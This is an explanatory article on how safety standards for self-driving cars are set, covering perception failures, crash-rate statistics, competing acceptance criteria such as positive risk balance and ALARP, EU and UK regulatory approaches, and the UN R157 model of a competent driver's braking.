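# Safety standards for self-driving cars: acceptable failure rates, statistical proof and safe stopping when perception is uncertain

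## What a self-driving car does and how it can fail

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose hardware and software do all the driving, with no person watching the road. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs self-driving taxis in American cities, and Baidu runs them in China under the name Apollo. Like other vehicles, these cars sometimes crash. Their safety rules come partly from international technical standards, which engineers write and manufacturers apply, and partly from law. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) contrasts Europe's type approval, in which an authority must approve a vehicle model, with voluntary self-assessment by manufacturers in the United States. In June 2026 a United Nations body, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New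 global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, manufacturers must show that the vehicle drives at least as well as a competent human, and must keep monitoring and reporting its performance once in use.

### One moment of driving

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour along a street lined with parked vehicles, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 25 metres ahead. The car's cameras record images, its radar measures distance and relative speed with radio waves, and its lidar measures distance with laser pulses. Perception software turns these measurements into a list of objects, each with a position, a speed and a probable class (pedestrian, cyclist, van). For the first fraction of a second, the sensors detect only a head and a shoulder above the van's bonnet, so the software may assign the class "pedestrian" a moderate probability.

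The software then predicts where each object could be over the next few seconds. The pedestrian, for example, may keep walking, stop, or step back. Planning software checks possible maneuvers, such as braking hard or steering around the pedestrian, against those predicted paths, the traffic rules and the vehicles nearby. Control software converts the chosen maneuver into brake pressure and steering angle. The cycle repeats many times a second, with new measurements each time.

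The car has little margin for delay. At 30 miles per hour, it travels 13.4 metres per second. If the brakes engage half a second after the pedestrian appears, the car covers 6.7 metres before it starts to slow. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, it needs another 15 metres to stop (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration). It therefore stops after about 22 metres, 3 metres short of the pedestrian. If the car takes half a second longer to detect the pedestrian, it reaches the pedestrian's position at about 14 miles per hour.

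An error at one stage of this chain affects the stages after it. Planning software works from the list of objects, so if a pedestrian is missing from the list, the software can't plan for them, however good it is. Some developers train a single neural network to handle most of the steps from sensor data to driving motions. The network still has to do the same work internally, but engineers find it harder to locate where an error arose.

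### Who is driving

Engineers call all the hardware and software that drive the car an automated driving system, or ADS. Kröger and Brettin compiled a definition from European, German and Swiss rules, which differ slightly in wording. By their definition, an ADS can obey traffic law, perform the moment-to-moment task of driving, handle all normal and reasonably foreseeable traffic situations, and recognise both its own malfunctions and the limits of the conditions for which it was built. Recognising those limits is the hard part, because the ADS must detect when its information has become poor, often using only that information.

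Those conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), which covers the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which a given ADS is meant to work. A taxi service's ODD might be the streets of one city, at up to 45 miles per hour, without snow. Software can check a boundary on a map with near certainty, but weather limits are harder to check because visibility falls by degrees and a bank of fog may cover only 200 metres of road. Kröger and Brettin classify local fog as a disturbance that can stop a car inside its ODD, and a lack of reliable sensor data as reaching the ODD's limit, but a single patch of fog can fit both categories.

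SAE International, an engineering body, sorts vehicles into six levels of automation, from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time, but a human driver must watch the road throughout and correct mistakes. At level 3, the car drives itself within its ODD, and the human may do something else but must take over on request. A level 4 car needs no human to take over within its ODD, so a taxi can drive with nobody in it. A level 5 car would have no ODD limits. Only levels 3 to 5 involve an ADS; the lower levels are driver assistance.

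A level 2 car relies partly on its driver's attention for safety, even when it takes a bend exactly as a level 4 car would. If its software misses a pedestrian, that leads to a crash only if the driver misses the pedestrian too. A level 2 car's crash record therefore reflects both the software and the driver, and is poor evidence of how the software would perform alone.

### Three sources of harm

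A component can break. In the street scene, the forward camera might lose power just as the pedestrian steps out. The technical standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in electrical or electronic systems. These include programming errors, because they make software depart from its specification. The usual defences are duplicate parts and continuous self-diagnosis. If the camera stops sending images, other components can detect the loss, and the ADS can slow the car using its remaining sensors.

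Harm can also arise when nothing is broken. If there is fog between the car and the van, the camera and lidar may both work as designed, but the fog washes out the image and scatters the laser light, and the perception software leaves a pedestrian off its list. This is a functional insufficiency, a hazard that exists because the system as designed cannot perceive or judge a situation correctly. ISO 21448 is the standard that covers it. Ordinary self-diagnosis doesn't detect the problem, because every component passes its check. Engineers also can't measure the danger on a test bench, as they can the life of a power supply. How often the insufficiency leads to harm depends on how often fog and a pedestrian occur together on the road, so the same car can be safer in a dry city than in a foggy one.

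Finally, another road user can cause the collision. Suppose a driver runs a red light and hits the side of a self-driving car that is crossing on green. The ADS appears not to have malfunctioned or misjudged anything, but the law does not excuse it from every consequence of other people's mistakes. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) cites an earlier UN regulation, R157, under which an ADS must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. This collision is foreseeable because people do run red lights. Whether it is preventable depends on details such as how long the other car is visible. The ADS has time to brake if that car is in plain view for two seconds, but not if it emerges from behind a lorry a quarter of a second before impact. Op den Camp and de Gelder would judge foreseeability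 from statistics on how often each situation occurs, and preventability by comparison with a safe and competent human driver, though they say that how to measure what such a driver can prevent needs further research.

Broken parts are a small share of the dangers engineers have to consider. Kröger and Brettin collected nearly thirty reasons why an ADS might have to stop its car. These include hardware faults, software errors and loss of power, but far more concern the surroundings or the people in them, such as flash ice, landslides, dirty road markings, roadworks with unusual signs and interference by passengers. One group covers events the designers never considered. Kröger and Brettin do not claim that the list is complete, and it does not show how often each reason occurs, but it suggests that a car with perfectly reliable components could still fail in many ways.

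### Failure as a rate

To say that a car "sometimes" fails is of little use to a regulator. A failure rate puts a number on it, by dividing the events by the exposure, which is the amount of driving in which they could have happened:

*failure rate = number of events ÷ exposure*

A fleet that has 12 crashes in 3 million miles has a rate of 4 crashes per million miles. Exposure can also be measured in hours or trips, and the choice affects comparisons. At an average of 30 miles per hour, 4 crashes per million miles equals 120 crashes per million hours. At 60 miles per hour, it equals 240.

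Which events are counted matters even more. US official statistics include a death only if it follows within 30 days of a crash that involves a motor vehicle on a public road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, used this definition and counted 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 1.19 per 100 million vehicle miles. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, counted 42,789 for the same year, or 1.30. Both used the same total of 3,294 billion miles, so the 9% gap comes entirely from the number of deaths counted. A self-driving fleet that exactly matched one of these rates could look safer or more dangerous than human drivers if its operator compared it with the other.

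A collision between two cars counts as one crash in national totals, although it involves two vehicles. The chance per mile that a particular vehicle will be in a crash is therefore higher than the national crash rate. If an operator counts every crash involving one of its cars and compares its rate with the national one, its fleet looks worse than it is. If it leaves out crashes it blames on other drivers, its fleet looks better than it is, unless it does the same for the human figures.

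A rate alone also doesn't distinguish a scraped bumper from a death unless the two are counted separately. Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a fuller measure of risk. For each situation a car may meet within its ODD, they multiply the situation's frequency by the probability that it ends in a crash and by the severity of the consequences, and add up the products. A very rare situation that is usually deadly can contribute as much to the total as a common one that causes only minor damage.

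### How often human drivers crash

NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) has the most recent full set of official US figures. The agency counts each fatal crash and estimates the others from a sample of police reports. The last column and the crash rates in the table come from dividing the agency's totals.

| Event | Number in 2024 | Per 100 million vehicle miles | Miles per event |
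|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 39,254 | 1.19 | 84 million |
| Fatal crash | 36,297 | 1.10 | 91 million |
| Person injured | 2,422,195 | 74 | 1.4 million |
| Injury crash (not fatal) | 1,676,700 | 51 | 2.0 million |
| Any police-reported crash | 6,180,241 | 188 | 0.53 million |

There were about 46 injury crashes for every fatal one, and only one police-reported crash in 170 killed anybody. The frequency of death was about 0.000000012 per mile driven. Human drivers kill many people because they drive an enormous total distance, even though a death on any given mile is very unlikely. The National Safety Council puts the number of licensed drivers at 241 million, which works out to about 13,700 miles per driver in 2024 and one death for every 6,100 years of driving.

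The rate has fallen since. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths that year, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. For the first half of 2026, NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates 16,750 deaths and a rate of 1.02, which Claims Journal's *US Traffic Deaths Fall in First Half of 2026* (2026) describes as the lowest since 2014. Comparing this half-year rate with the full-year 1.10 slightly overstates the decline, because American roads are regularly deadlier in the second half of the year. In 2025 the rate rose from 1.05 in the first two quarters to 1.15 in the last two, so 1.02 should be compared with 1.05.

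A national average also hides large differences between places. In NHTSA's estimates for 2025, Rhode Island had 0.47 deaths per 100 million miles and New Mexico had 1.59, more than three times as many. California, at 1.11, was close to the average, while Arizona had 1.50. A fleet that drives in only one or two cities needs to be compared with human drivers on the same kind of roads. But rates for small areas are unsteady because they are based on few deaths. In Washington, D.C., deaths fell from 47 to 25 in a single year, and the rate dropped from 1.37 to 0.75.

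The average also includes every sort of driver. Of the people who died on US roads in 2024, 30% died in crashes in which at least one driver was over the alcohol limit of 0.08 grams per decilitre that NHTSA uses to define impairment, and 29% died in crashes that involved speeding (the two groups overlap). Drunk and reckless drivers push up the average. An ADS does not drink, so if it only matched the average, its deaths would have to come from other causes.

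The first question for a safety standard is whether the car must be as safe as this average or as safe as a careful and competent driver, meaning one who is skilled, attentive and sober. The second is how a manufacturer can show that its car meets the limit when the event that matters most happens about once in 90 million miles. The third is what the car should do in the fog, when it can no longer rely on its perception. Regulators want it to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, but Kröger and Brettin point out that a stopped car is not necessarily safe.

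## What counts as an acceptable risk

Engineering standards define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, so a car can count as safe and still sometimes kill people. How much risk is reasonable depends on what a society will tolerate. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) describes a gap between these moral attitudes and a limit that engineers can apply. Engineers call such a limit an acceptance criterion, and a vehicle must meet it before release.

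Under ISO 21448, the standard for functional insufficiencies, manufacturers choose the reasoning behind their criterion for acceptable risk. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four approaches from the standard: positive risk balance, GAMAB, minimum endogenous mortality and ALARP. All four compare the new risk with a benchmark, but the benchmarks differ, so the same car can be acceptable under one approach and unacceptable under another.

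### Four rationales

Under positive risk balance, a self-driving car is acceptable if it causes less harm overall than a benchmark of human driving. Op den Camp and de Gelder use a human driver in a state-of-the-art vehicle as the benchmark, and they count injuries as well as deaths. A new car with automatic emergency braking is a stricter benchmark than the average car on the road, which is many years old.

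GAMAB stands for the French *globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good". Its benchmark is an existing system that does the same job, such as a taxi service or an earlier model of robotaxi. Taken literally, the phrase only requires a new system to equal the old one, though Op den Camp and de Gelder describe GAMAB as a requirement to exceed it. The standard tightens over time because each improved system becomes the benchmark for the next.

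Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) uses a benchmark unrelated to driving, the yearly risk of dying from natural causes at the age when that risk is lowest, in late childhood. By a convention from European railway engineering, that risk is about 2 in 10,000 a year, and a single new technology may add no more than a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000 per person per year.

ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable", comes from British safety law. Whoever creates a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents. Showing that a risk meets this standard therefore requires a study of which further measures are feasible and what they cost. Regulators usually add an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable however much it would cost to reduce.

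### One robotaxi service under all four

Suppose a company runs 10,000 robotaxis in a city of a million people, and each car drives 50,000 miles a year, for a total of 500 million. Suppose also that the true death rates are known, although measuring them takes an enormous number of miles. Human drivers in the city average 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean six deaths a year over the fleet's distance. The city's human taxi drivers, who are sober professionals on slow streets, average 0.8, which would mean four. The robotaxis average 1.0, so they kill five people a year.

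The service has a positive risk balance against average drivers but fails GAMAB against taxis. The fairer comparison depends partly on how the passengers would otherwise have travelled. The service prevents about one death a year if they would have driven themselves, but leads to about one more death a year if they would have taken a taxi, and may lead to nearly five more if they would have taken the train.

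Five deaths among a million residents is 0.5 per 100,000, half of the MEM limit. But the risk isn't spread evenly. If half of the dead are passengers and every mile is driven with one passenger, a person who rides 10,000 miles a year has a yearly risk of 5 in 100,000, five times the limit. Anyone who rides more than 2,000 miles a year exceeds it. Ordinary driving also exceeds the limit, since American road deaths in 2024 were 11.5 per 100,000 in a population of about 340 million. Yet MEM can be very lenient on a small fleet, because it averages the deaths over all residents. A fleet of only 100 cars with ten times the human death rate would kill 0.6 people a year in this city, far below the limit.

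ALARP requires the company to consider what it could still improve. Suppose a side-facing radar costs $500 per car per year, or $5 million for the fleet, and prevents one death a year. If the regulator values preventing a death at $13 million, the company must fit the radar. It would not have to fit a sensor that costs $300 million a year and prevents one death a year.

| Rationale | Benchmark | Verdict on the service |
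|---|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | Average human driving, 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles | Acceptable |
| GAMAB | The city's taxis, 0.8 per 100 million miles | Unacceptable |
| MEM | 1 added death per 100,000 people a year | Acceptable on average, unacceptable for frequent riders |
| ALARP | The cost of further measures | Unacceptable until the company fits the radar |

With the radar, the robotaxis would kill four people a year, the same number as the taxis. ALARP would require the radar even if the fleet were already far safer than any human driver, whereas the other three rationales give a company no reason to improve once it is below the limit. But a fleet that is less safe than the taxis can satisfy ALARP if no affordable measure would make it safer.

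### The European figure

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, combines several of these ideas. In its original wording, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall for occupants and other road users than with a manually driven vehicle "in comparable transportation services and situations". This is close to GAMAB. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers and the state of technology.

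People often quote 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, as the European limit. The figure comes from a note to this rule, which calls it "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria" that "could be considered" for market introduction. It is based on accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer may use other metrics and methods if it can show that these lead to an absence of unreasonable risk. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation, including its rules on how a manufacturer's safety management must cover its suppliers.

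Human driving causes 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, which at 30 miles per hour is 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. The indicative figure is 3.6 times lower, equal to one death per 300 million miles at that speed. At 60 miles per hour it would be one per 600 million miles, and at 15 miles per hour one per 150 million. A limit per hour therefore allows slower vehicles more deaths per mile. The human rate used here is American, and many European countries have fewer deaths per mile, so the gap there would be smaller.

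At 1.0 death per 100 million miles, the imagined robotaxis cause 3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. This is three times the indicative figure, and the robotaxis are also more dangerous than the city's taxis. If the company reduces the rate to 0.6 deaths per 100 million miles, the fleet becomes safer than the taxis, but its hourly rate is still 1.8 times the indicative figure. The fleet could still win approval, because the figure is only an example.

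In *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426*, guidance from the European Commission's research centre, Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues (2024) match each kind of automated service with a human one (a robotaxi with a taxi, a shuttle with a bus) and allow rates per kilometre or per trip as well as per hour. They also point out that a figure for the whole transport system does not fit any particular vehicle or place, and that it mixes competent drivers with all the others. People involved in fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative of careful drivers. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could compensate by setting a stricter threshold, but they do not say how much stricter.

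This flexibility lets a company choose much of the standard by which it is judged. The European Transport Safety Council, a non-profit group in Brussels, objected to that in its comments on the draft and wanted regulators to set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers to demonstrate that they comply. Setting a single number is difficult because it would have to apply to both a slow campus shuttle and a truck on a motorway. The United Kingdom has refused to set a numerical target.

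### The argument for early release

If human driving kills tens of thousands of people every year, a strict limit that delays self-driving cars also leads to deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute, made this case in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). They compared allowing self-driving cars on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

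*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 futures that RAND examined. In the first, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They become about 90% safer by 2035, drive 80% of all miles after 40 years and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, the cars are already nearly perfect when they go on sale in 2040. They reach 80% of miles sooner, after 30 years, but save only 580,000 lives by 2070. Across all the futures, according to passages from the report quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives in the short term in "nearly all conditions" and in the long term under every combination explored.

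A simplified calculation shows where the lives come from:

*lives saved in a year = deaths without the cars × their share of miles × how much safer they are*

If 37,000 people die on the roads each year, self-driving cars that drive 10% of miles and are 10% safer than human drivers would save 370 lives a year. Cars that drive 80% of miles and are 90% safer would save about 26,600. Nearly all the benefit comes later, when the cars are widely used and much safer, so early release is valuable mainly if it helps them reach that stage sooner, which depends on several assumptions.

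The calculation assumes that each mile in a self-driving car replaces a mile of average human driving, but that average includes drunk drivers. Suppose the average is 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and a sober driver's rate is 0.84. A car that is 10% safer than average has a rate of 1.08, so a sober driver who switches to it adds to the risk. The policy would save lives at once only if the first buyers included enough dangerous drivers. Robotaxis might replace more dangerous driving than private self-driving cars would, since people who have been drinking are likely customers.

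Kalra and Groves also assume that the cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, because machine-learning software learns from varied experience, which small test fleets with safety drivers collect slowly. This is plausible, but developers can also learn from simulation and from supervised driving, where a human can prevent the crash the software would have had. Not every software update makes a car safer. If a test fleet could reach near perfection in five years, waiting would do much less harm than in the second future, where that takes twenty years longer.

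RAND explains that its model calculates the consequences of whatever the user assumes about how quickly people will adopt the cars and how quickly the cars will improve. It doesn't predict either. Reaching the same conclusion in 500 futures shows that the conclusion holds for many different numbers, but it isn't evidence that the assumptions those futures share are true.

Another premise is that the public will tolerate the deaths that early self-driving cars cause. Kalra herself warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and lead to the greatest loss of life of all. She thought the right threshold was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving company, when the report came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.

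The argument also rests on the moral premise that the best policy is the one with the fewest total deaths. That premise alone would permit more than Kalra and Groves propose. If cars 10% more dangerous than human drivers drove 1% of all miles, they would cause 37 extra deaths a year. If that experience brought forward a year in which the technology saves 26,600 lives, the premise would favor releasing the cars. Most people would hesitate to let a company do this, partly because the 37 deaths are certain while the later gain is a forecast. Requiring a positive risk balance at release rules this out, so anyone who accepts early release only for cars that are already safer than human drivers is relying on something besides total deaths.

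The argument is strong against demanding near perfection, because a long delay leads to more deaths under most assumptions. It gives much less support to 10% as the right threshold. Kalra and Groves also acknowledged that there was no accepted method for showing that a car had reached a given level of safety. A 10% improvement is also much harder to demonstrate than a large one.

### The risks that people say they accept

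*How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (Liu, Yang and Xu, 2019) surveyed 499 people in China and found that they implicitly wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. This figure was calculated from their answers, not asked for directly. One group considered human-driven vehicles and the other self-driving ones. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, as "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept". The study counted the last two answers as acceptance and fitted a curve to the share of each group that accepted each risk. It then used the curves to find the risk that a given share of each group would accept, and compared the two groups' risks to get the ratio.

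The method avoids a weakness of direct questions, which let people pick a large round number without consequence. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated it with 549 people in South Korea and reanalysed the Chinese answers. The average ratio varied with the kind of harm. For fatal risks it was 5.5 in South Korea and 4.7 in China. For injuries it was 4.0 in South Korea and 2.4 in China, and for property damage it was 3.5 in both countries.

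The absolute answers are harder to use as a standard. Half of the Korean respondents would accept at most 1 death per 100,000 people a year from human-driven vehicles and 0.22 from self-driving ones. The actual Korean figure was 8.5. In China, the corresponding limits were 0.21 and 0.05, and the actual figure was 18.8. If regulators enforced the limits most respondents gave, they would have to ban human driving too, yet people in both countries use the roads every day.

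People seem to accept less risk from self-driving cars than from human drivers partly because they trust the cars less. In a further experiment, Liu, Wang and Vincent asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car, each described as being as safe as human drivers are on average. The students accepted less risk from the self-driving car, and lower trust rather than greater fear accounted for the difference.

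*How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) examined how safe a self-driving car would have to be for individuals in the United States to ride in it. The first survey had 1,745 usable responses from a nationally representative sample. Half of the respondents chose the minimum safety, relative to the average driver, at which they would ride in a self-driving car from a company such as Uber, and the other half did the same for a human driver. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. At 75% and 90% safer, people were more willing to ride with a human than in an equally safe self-driving car.

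All respondents also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did, and the median answer was 66%. This overconfidence matters because people compare the car with themselves. In the self-driving group, those who thought they were more than 90% safer than average had about a quarter of the odds of accepting a car at that level, compared with those who rated themselves lower. Respondents could not report being worse than average, so Shariff and colleagues ran a second survey in which people ranked themselves as a percentile, and found the same link between self-rating and demands. They then tested whether they could correct people's inflated view of their own driving, but concluded that the biases behind these demands are hard to overcome.

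These answers affect the early-release argument in two ways. If so few people would ride in a car that is 10% safer, releasing it early won't produce many miles of experience. And if people demand a fourfold or fivefold improvement for fatal risks, a fleet only slightly safer than human drivers could face the backlash that Kalra feared. But the survey questions were hypothetical, and people may become more tolerant once they have ridden in such cars or seen them on their street. The surveys are better evidence of how the public might react to a standard than of what the standard should be.

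### Who bears the risk

Self-driving cars could reduce total deaths while increasing the risk to some road users. Suppose that, over a billion miles, average human drivers kill nine vehicle occupants and three pedestrians, while a self-driving fleet covering the same distance on the same streets kills two occupants and four pedestrians. Total deaths fall from 12 to six, but a pedestrian is a third more likely to be killed. This could happen if the cars were excellent at avoiding other vehicles but poor at detecting pedestrians in dark clothing at night.

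The fleet has a clearly positive risk balance and satisfies the European definition of reasonable risk, which is worded in terms of the overall risk for occupants and other road users together. The problem wouldn't make the fleet fail MEM either, because four deaths in a city of a million people are well within its limit. The fleet would fail ALARP, but only if engineers could improve pedestrian detection at a proportionate cost.

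Many people would object that the added danger falls on pedestrians, who did not choose it and get nothing in return, unlike the passengers, who chose to ride and got a journey. One remedy is to require that the risk does not rise for any group of road users. In this example, that rule would keep the fleet off the road because of one additional pedestrian death, and seven more occupants would die. Someone has to judge whether that is right, because it cannot be determined from accident data.

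A car could also be worse for particular kinds of pedestrians, such as children, wheelchair users or people crossing in the dark, but checking many groups separately makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator checked 20 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each, a car that was no worse for anyone would still have about a 64% chance of failing at least one check (if the checks were independent). Smaller groups also have fewer deaths, so each comparison needs more driving. A workable rule would probably cover a few broad groups, such as pedestrians, cyclists and occupants, and count injuries as well as deaths.

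### The case against a purely statistical standard

Philip Koopman, an engineer, and William Widen, a law professor, object to relying on a total for another reason. According to Braun and colleagues, they use the term "risk subsidy" for cases where a system behaves unacceptably in specific conditions but the lives it saves elsewhere outweigh the harm. A fleet might prevent hundreds of drunk-driving deaths but regularly fail to stop for children leaving a school bus. No court would excuse a human driver who ran over a child on the grounds that he had avoided many other crashes.

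The objection also applies when nobody has died yet. A car that repeatedly passes stopped school buses at speed may drive millions of miles before it hits a child, and its death rate will be zero until then. A purely statistical standard gives the manufacturer no reason to correct the fault before then. Koopman (2023), in *How safe is safe enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, treats the governance of deployment as the leading ethical issue, meaning who decides that a car is safe enough and on what data.

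Defenders of a statistical standard can reply that nobody can list every kind of unacceptable behaviour in advance. Braun and colleagues accept that it is impossible to foresee and treat each risk separately in an open environment such as road traffic, and that engineers therefore need an aggregate measure as well. Under a standard made up only of forbidden behaviours, a car could pass every item and then kill people in situations missing from the list. Such a standard could also keep a fleet much safer than human drivers off the road because of a rare fault, and the deaths human drivers caused in the meantime would matter as much as deaths caused by the fault.

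Both replies are good reasons to keep the total as a limit, but not to make it the only one. The European Commission already adds requirements for particular situations. In urban and rural driving, a car travelling at up to 60 kilometres per hour must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 kilometres per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the car must reduce its speed by at least 20 kilometres per hour before impact. The car that braked late for the pedestrian behind the van, and slowed from 30 to 14 miles per hour, would meet this requirement. A car that failed it could not compensate with an excellent record on motorways.

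Engineers can also set a statistical limit for each hazard. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from ISO 21448 about automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that may brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there. The rate of such false braking must not exceed the rate at which human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the total distance people drive by the number of those collisions to get the average distance between them, and can then apply a safety factor to make the limit stricter. Good performance against other hazards cannot offset false braking under this limit.

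Limits for separate hazards can still conflict. If engineers make a robotaxi brake earlier whenever somebody stands near the kerb, it will hit fewer pedestrians, but it will also brake more often for people who never step out, and some of the cars behind will run into it. Total deaths show whether the change saves lives on balance, but manufacturers must still decide how many rear-end injuries to accept to avoid hitting one pedestrian. Two manufacturers could choose differently and both report a positive risk balance.

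## The careful and competent driver as a benchmark

The United Kingdom compares self-driving cars with careful and competent human drivers rather than with a numerical benchmark. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary decides whether to authorise a car for roads in Great Britain, based on whether it can drive itself safely and legally. To guide that decision, the government must publish a statement of safety principles with two aims: authorised cars should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and British roads should be safer with the cars than without them.

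Under British law, a driver already commits an offence if their driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply that test to a single overtaking manoeuvre, whereas a death rate means little until a fleet has driven many millions of miles. The benchmark also excludes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. UN Regulation 185, the global regulation of June 2026, also uses this benchmark.

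### The British draft

Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, reviewed the subject for four years. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles: statement of safety principles consultation* (2026), they proposed three possible standards for a self-driving car:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
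- as safe as a human driver who does not cause a crash through their own fault
- safer overall than the average human driver

The possible standards range from beating the average driver, which is the easiest, to matching a driver who never causes a crash, which is the hardest because even careful people occasionally make mistakes. Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that the cars should be safer than human drivers in general but disagreed about how much safer, and the commissions recommended leaving the choice to ministers. When the previous government proposed the careful and competent driver as the standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

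The draft statement, published in June 2026, keeps that standard and describes it as a minimum. It contains ten principles, under which a self-driving car should:

1. follow traffic law and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt its driving to the road and weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone
7. interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk in a collision
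8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits for which its makers designed it
10. suit the territory where it will operate

The government took comments on this draft until 9 September 2026. Most of the principles describe behaviour because most people describe good driving that way. The department commissioned six public workshops, in which participants talked about anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed, not about crash statistics. They moderately supported the benchmark, and supported it more once they understood that it was stricter than one based on the average driver, but they often found the phrase "careful and competent driver" ambiguous.

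Principle 6 is relevant to the earlier example of a fleet that halved total deaths but killed a third more pedestrians. The consultation's commentary says that better road safety should not come at the expense of any group, but the principle itself rules out only a "disproportionate" increase in risk to a group. The transport secretary would therefore have to decide whether a rise of a third was disproportionate.

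If a company compares its car with human drivers to prove its case, Principle 10 requires data that come from comparable places and sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. Showing that the car crashes less often than the average driver in Arizona would not be enough.

Examiners are already turning these behaviours into tests. Britain's driving test agency has worked with the vehicle certification agency to adapt its examiners' assessment framework to self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as someone skilled enough to enter driving examiner training.

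The Department for Transport reasons that if individual cars behave like careful and competent drivers, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers, but this doesn't necessarily follow. An examiner can judge a human candidate in under an hour without checking whether they can recognise a person carrying a mattress, because nearly everyone who takes the test can. A self-driving car might handle every junction on the test route perfectly and still fail to recognise that person. Tests of behaviour therefore have to cover far more situations for a machine than for a human.

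### Why the draft has no number

Some people suggested that the government set a numerical standard, such as requiring self-driving cars to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, or to be as safe as the safest certain percentage of drivers. The department gives three reasons for not including a numerical standard.

It does not expect to have enough data, because no company runs self-driving cars at scale in Great Britain, and trials are too small and too local to produce statistically significant results in the short to medium term. It also lacks a sound benchmark. Crash rates differ between types of road, local figures are sparse, official statistics may not cover the full range of collisions, and some police forces have had problems collecting them. Finally, the transport secretary must decide before the cars are on the road, and crash statistics accumulate only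 afterwards.

These are good reasons not to use a number at authorisation, but they don't rule one out later, when a large fleet has driven for several years. The government already has a numerical target for the roads as a whole, since its January 2026 strategy aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035. The Act also requires a yearly report on how the cars perform, including whether they meet the Act's two aims. To write that report, officials will need to know how often careful and competent drivers crash. Police records can show whether a driver was drunk, but not reliably whether a sober one was careful, so using a kind of driver as the benchmark instead of a number only postpones the problem of measurement.

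### A driver made of equations

Engineers can work around the missing statistics by modelling how a careful and competent driver would respond to a given emergency. UN Regulation 157 includes two such models. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a car drives itself at up to 130 kilometres per hour and asks a human to take over when necessary. If the simulated driver avoids the crash, the regulation classes the situation as preventable, and the car is expected to avoid the crash too.

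The simpler of the two models can only brake. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 60 kilometres per hour, and a car in the next lane, travelling at a steady 40, moves across in front of it. The gap between them shrinks by 5.56 metres every second. The model starts timing the driver's response when the centre of the other car is more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, because drivers normally wander that far without meaning to change lanes. The simulated driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity, or 7.6 metres per second squared.

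| Phase | Duration | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.40 s | 2.2 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 4.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.60 s | 2.9 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.43 s | 0.7 m |
| Total | 2.18 s | 10.0 m |

The simulated driver avoids the crash if the gap is more than 10 metres when timing starts. Nearly two thirds of that distance is used up before the driver brakes, so the result depends mostly on the assumed reaction time. If the gap is only 8 metres, the simulated driver hits the other car at a relative speed of about 18 kilometres per hour, and the model classes the crash as unpreventable.

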